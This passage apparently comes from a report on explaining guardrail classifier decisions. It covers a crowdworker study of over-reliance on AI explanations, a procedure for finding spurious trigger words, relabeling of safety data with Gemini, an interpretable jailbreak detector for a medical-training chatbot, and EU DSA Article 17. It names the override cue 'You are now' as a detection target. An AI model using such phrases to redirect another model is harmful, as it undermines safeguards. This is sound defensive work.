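People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) tested whether explanations prevent this, using 1,626 crowdworkers with about 100 in each condition. Each person either judged whether reviews were positive or negative, for either 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system gave them advice that was right for 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions, about as often as people working alone.

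Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words chosen by LIME, much like the words a guardrail marks. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument, which is closer to a reasoning trace.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. The difference between the last two isn't significant, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. Highlights there raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

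Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. On the beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's help as useful when an expert had chosen the highlights, compared with 57% when participants saw only the AI's confidence, but the expert's highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Several earlier studies reported that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal and colleagues point out that in those studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%. In such cases, explanations can help just by persuading people to follow the AI.

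If explanations lead reviewers to accept more of a guardrail's alarms, the effect on accuracy depends on what share of the alarms is correct. In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flagged prompts are unsafe. Suppose that without explanations a reviewer upholds 90% of the correct alarms and 20% of the false ones, and that explanations raise both rates by 5 percentage points. With explanations, the reviewer upholds four or five more correct alarms but about 25 more false ones, and the share of right decisions falls from 82% to 78%. If acceptance rises equally for correct and false alarms, explanations improve accuracy only when more than half of the alarms are correct.

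Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for both answers, either always or only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the AI's doubtful advice, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. ARBITER's safe and unsafe hypotheses would similarly show a reviewer both sides. They might reduce over-reliance, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that this alone would improve decisions.

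### What the guardrail papers tested

The papers on LEG, ARBITER and LR-GUARD assess the quality of word labels or reasoning traces, but don't test whether these help anyone make better or faster decisions.

The two annotators who read ARBITER's traces for Islam and colleagues also checked their form, and both judged that in about 85% of the traces each hypothesis supported its own side and the deliberation led to a choice between them. The annotators agreed with each other on at least 95% of the traces for every question, so people can judge consistently whether a trace is well formed.

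The crowdworker experiment suggests that some reviewers would follow a well-formed trace to the wrong decision, particularly if it reads well.

### Finding a spurious cue and fixing it

Developers are less exposed to this risk because they can test what an explanation suggests before acting on it. For the word "kill", this could take four steps:

1. Collect the guardrail's false alarms and count the words it marks. If "kill" is near the top, it is a suspect.
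2. Replace "kill" with "stop" in the harmless prompts and run the guardrail again. If many verdicts change to safe, the word probably caused those false alarms.
3. Add harmless prompts containing "kill" to the training data, correct any wrong labels, and retrain.
4. Test the old and new versions on fresh prompts containing "kill", both harmless and harmful. The harmful ones show whether the classifier has merely learned to ignore the word.

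The last step needs enough prompts. A fall in the false-positive rate from 20% to 8% is about 3.5 standard errors with 200 harmless prompts, which is very unlikely to be chance, but only about one standard error with 20.

LEG's marks are useful for this search when the cue is an alarming word. For a cue such as "You are now" at the start of a prompt, a developer would do better to run LIME on the prompt classifier or inspect how much each token contributes to LEG's verdict.

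Sometimes the spurious cue is in the labels. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a guardrail from their company, FutureAGI. They audited the public datasets they had collected and found that many labels depended on keywords and ignored context. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write out its reasoning, an explanation and a new label for each item, and then checked samples themselves. Gemini's label differed from the original for 20.9% of the 48,218 texts. It changed 9,738 from unsafe to safe and only 341 from safe to unsafe, as one would expect if keywords had produced many false alarms.

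These counts show how much the labels changed, but not how many of the changes were right. The 48,218 texts also include the test sets, so a classifier trained on Gemini's labels could score well on the new test labels partly by sharing Gemini's mistakes. A fair test after this kind of relabeling needs labels from people who haven't seen the model's answers.

### Classifiers built on readable features

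Developers can also build a classifier on a few features that people understand, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes such a classifier for 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients. Its definition of "jailbreak" is broader than usual and includes any attempt to pull the simulation off task.

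Six annotators rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. Four encoders learned to predict these ratings, one each. A second classifier then decides from the four predicted scores alone. One of the seven types they tried was logistic regression, which calculates the probability p of a jailbreak from

log[p/(1 − p)] = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄,

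where the x's are the four scores and the other letters are learned numbers. Raising the professionalism score x₁ by one point multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by e^w₁, whatever the other scores are. An auditor can read this whole step from five numbers, and a reviewer can see whether a low score for relevance or for ethics led to the alarm.

The test set had 281 messages, 61 of them jailbreaks. Logistic regression caught 52 with 22 false alarms, an F1 of 77. The best of the seven, a random forest, caught 50 with 17 false alarms, an F1 of 78, but it is much harder to read because it combines many decision trees. Using the annotators' own ratings instead of the predicted ones raised the best F1 to 87, so the encoders cause much of the error. Nguyen and colleagues didn't train an encoder directly on the jailbreak labels, so the accuracy lost by using only four scores is unknown.

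The explanation also covers only the last step. A developer can see that a message scored low on professionalism, but the encoder that produced the score is as opaque as any other.

Still, the design makes some errors easier to diagnose. The detector missed "Listen to his forehead", which is polite and sounds medical but is clinically meaningless, and none of the four features measures whether a request makes clinical sense. It also missed students who politely asked for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding features for clinical actions and for following the exercise, but they didn't retrain the detector to test them.

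### Does EU law require reasons for a blocked prompt?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting providers to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions they impose because they consider information from the user illegal or contrary to their terms. These restrictions include removing or demoting specific content, stopping payments, and suspending the service or the user's account. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request.

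On a plain reading, this duty doesn't cover an ordinary blocked prompt, because the guardrail stops the language model from answering but doesn't remove or hide anything the provider stores for the user. The duty is more likely to apply if a provider takes down a conversation that a user shared publicly, or suspends an account after repeated alarms. Even then, the service would have to count as hosting, and the Act's definitions don't mention chatbots.

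Where Article 17 applies, the statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means and the ways to contest the decision. A category label linked to a written rule would help identify the ground, and marked words could help show the facts. Article 17 doesn't require marked words or a reasoning trace.
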